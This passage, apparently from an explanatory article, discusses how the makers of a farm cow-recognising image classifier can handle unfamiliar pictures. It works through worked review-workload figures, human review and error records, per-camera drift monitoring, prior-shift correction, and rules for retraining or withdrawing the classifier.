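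The makers of the recogniser could easily repeat the mistake made with the memos. If they tested whether it refuses strange animals by showing it horses, which it was trained on, it would seem hopeless at refusing them.

### A label for everything else

The makers of a classifier could give it examples of unfamiliar things under a fifth label, "something else". Li and colleagues consider this the most natural fix but found that it works only for things similar to the examples. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "something else". The network then handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A classifier whose fifth label contained tractors and buckets would probably still label a llama "sheep".

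Adding llamas and goats to the fifth label would help with those animals. However, *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects* warns that examples very similar to a known label can make the classifier mark pictures as unknown that it used to label correctly. The makers would have to check that adding goats hadn't led the classifier to put sheep in the fifth label.

For the plant app, the post suggests first running a separate, simpler classifier that checks whether the picture shows leaves. If it doesn't, the app stops and displays a message that it found no crop. On-screen instructions can also get users to point the phone at a plant. A barn camera has no user to instruct, but an animal detector can screen its pictures in the same way. The detector would reject the pictures of buckets but not those of the llama, since a llama is also an animal.

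### A day's pictures

Some llamas will get through and some cows will be flagged, so the makers need to know how much work this creates. Suppose a farm's cameras take 10,000 pictures a day, of which 100 show something that isn't on the label list. The score catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

unfamiliar pictures caught: 0.80 × 100 = 80

false alarms: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

pictures to review: 80 + 495 = 575

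Only 80 of the 575, or 14%, are unfamiliar, and another 20 unfamiliar pictures pass unnoticed. At ten seconds a picture, the review takes about an hour and a half. The share depends heavily on how common unfamiliar pictures are:

| Unfamiliar pictures in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Flagged | Share of flagged pictures that are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 508 | 2% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 575 | 14% |
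| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 1,250 | 64% |

Trying to catch nearly every unfamiliar picture creates a lot of review work. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists an FPR@95 of 38.4% for the energy score with ResNet-50 on OpenOOD's far group, and 51.5% for the highest softmax probability. At those rates, catching 95 of the 100 unfamiliar pictures would mean reviewing about 3,900 pictures a day with energy and about 5,200 with softmax. The rates come from ImageNet, so the farm's could be better or worse.

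Some of the 495 false alarms are useful. Because unusual settings affect the scores, cows in snow or in a lorry will probably be over-represented among them, and these are the pictures the makers most need for retraining. Reviewing a burst of pictures together would shorten the review.

### Reviewing and recording

The classifier should hold a flagged picture for a person to check, rather than discard it or report it as an intruder. A person can see at once whether the picture shows a cow on a beach or a llama. A single score isn't enough to tell such cases apart. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that different kinds of unusual picture get heavily overlapping scores, and that accuracy dropped markedly when programs used these scores to distinguish the kinds.

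If the reviewer finds a cow in an unusual setting, the picture is labelled as a cow and added to the pool for retraining. Pictures of animals that aren't on the list of labels go into a separate pile. If many of these show goats, for example, the makers should consider adding a label for goats. A picture of an ordinary cow in a meadow needs no action, but if the reviewer gets many of them, the cut-off may be too strict.

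Reviewers also need to see some pictures that the score didn't flag, because otherwise they never see the recogniser's confident errors. Checking thirty a day, chosen at random, adds about five minutes. Only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged pictures show unfamiliar things, so the sample would turn up one or two such pictures a month. It is mainly useful for measuring how often the recogniser is right about ordinary pictures.

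For every error, the record should include the date, the camera, the classifier version, the classifier's label and scores, and the reviewer's label. With those details, the developers can count errors by group and find, for instance, that most of the missed cows come from one barn camera at night. They should keep some reviewed pictures out of retraining to test the next version on.

### New cameras, new seasons and a different mix of animals

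Gradual changes are hard to see in any single picture. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) recommends judging them from many pictures together. Suppose each of the farm's 20 cameras takes 500 pictures a day, of which about 29 are normally flagged. If the pictures were independent, the number flagged would rarely exceed 45 by chance. A camera with 200 flagged pictures has probably been knocked sideways or has a dirty lens. Since pictures from one camera come in bursts, the real numbers will vary more, so the makers should learn the normal range from a few weeks of records.

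The incoming pictures can change without a change in the number flagged. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), Anthony, Liang and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of factory parts. Most methods were worse at detecting a foreign mark when its colour differed from that of the object the classifier had learned to rely on. With a Mahalanobis score, AUROC for ink on skin photographs was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black. If the same holds for cattle pictures, a detector might flag a brown smear on the lens but miss a green one.

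Some changes don't need to be detected automatically. Farm staff know when they install a camera and when the first snow falls, so someone can review a few hundred pictures from that camera or that week, whatever their scores. This matters most in the classifier's first winter, when there are no pictures from earlier winters to compare with.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) proposes a detector that adjusts to changes in lighting and weather without retraining the classifier. That could reduce false alarms in a snowy week, but the makers would need to check that it doesn't also stop flagging a neighbour's goats.

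The mix of animals can change even if every animal looks the same as before. *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects* gives the example of an animal classifier used in the Amazon, where every reported penguin is presumably a mistake. The usual correction multiplies the odds by the change in how common the label is:

new odds on cow = old odds × (cows' share now / cows' share in training) × (others' share in training / others' share now)

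In the invented training set, half the pictures showed cows. Suppose the recogniser moves to a sheep farm where only 5% of pictures show cows. A confidence of 80% that a picture shows a cow means odds of 4 to 1. The corrected odds are 4 × (0.05/0.50) × (0.50/0.95) = 0.21 to 1, or a confidence of 17%. The makers should estimate the 5% from a random sample of reviewed pictures, since flagged pictures aren't typical. The correction assumes that the cows and sheep look as they did in training and that the original confidence was accurate. It can't help with llamas, because they have no label whose share could be adjusted.

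### When to retrain and when to switch off

Rules for retraining and withdrawal are easier to agree on before anything goes wrong. The invented company might promise 95% accuracy on the pictures it doesn't flag, and check this weekly on 200 of the randomly sampled pictures. If the recogniser gets 180 right, the interval, calculated as in the test on brown cows, is 85% to 93%, entirely below the promised 95%. If the pictures are independent, a recogniser that was 95% accurate would score this low by chance only about once in seven years of weekly checks.

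After one bad week, the company could have people label the affected pictures while somebody looks for the cause, which may be as simple as a cobweb. If the errors come from a setting that was rare in training, such as the barn at night, the makers would then retrain the classifier with the reviewed pictures. They would use the new version only if it passes the tests on held-out farms and loses no more accuracy in any group than they had agreed to accept.

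The recogniser needn't be withdrawn from the whole farm. If it works in the pasture but keeps failing in the barn, the farmer can go on using it outdoors and count the barn cows by hand. One week's sample of 200 pictures is too small to reveal this, because it includes only about ten from each of the 20 cameras. The makers should combine several weeks of results for each camera, and check more often where a missed animal would do harm.
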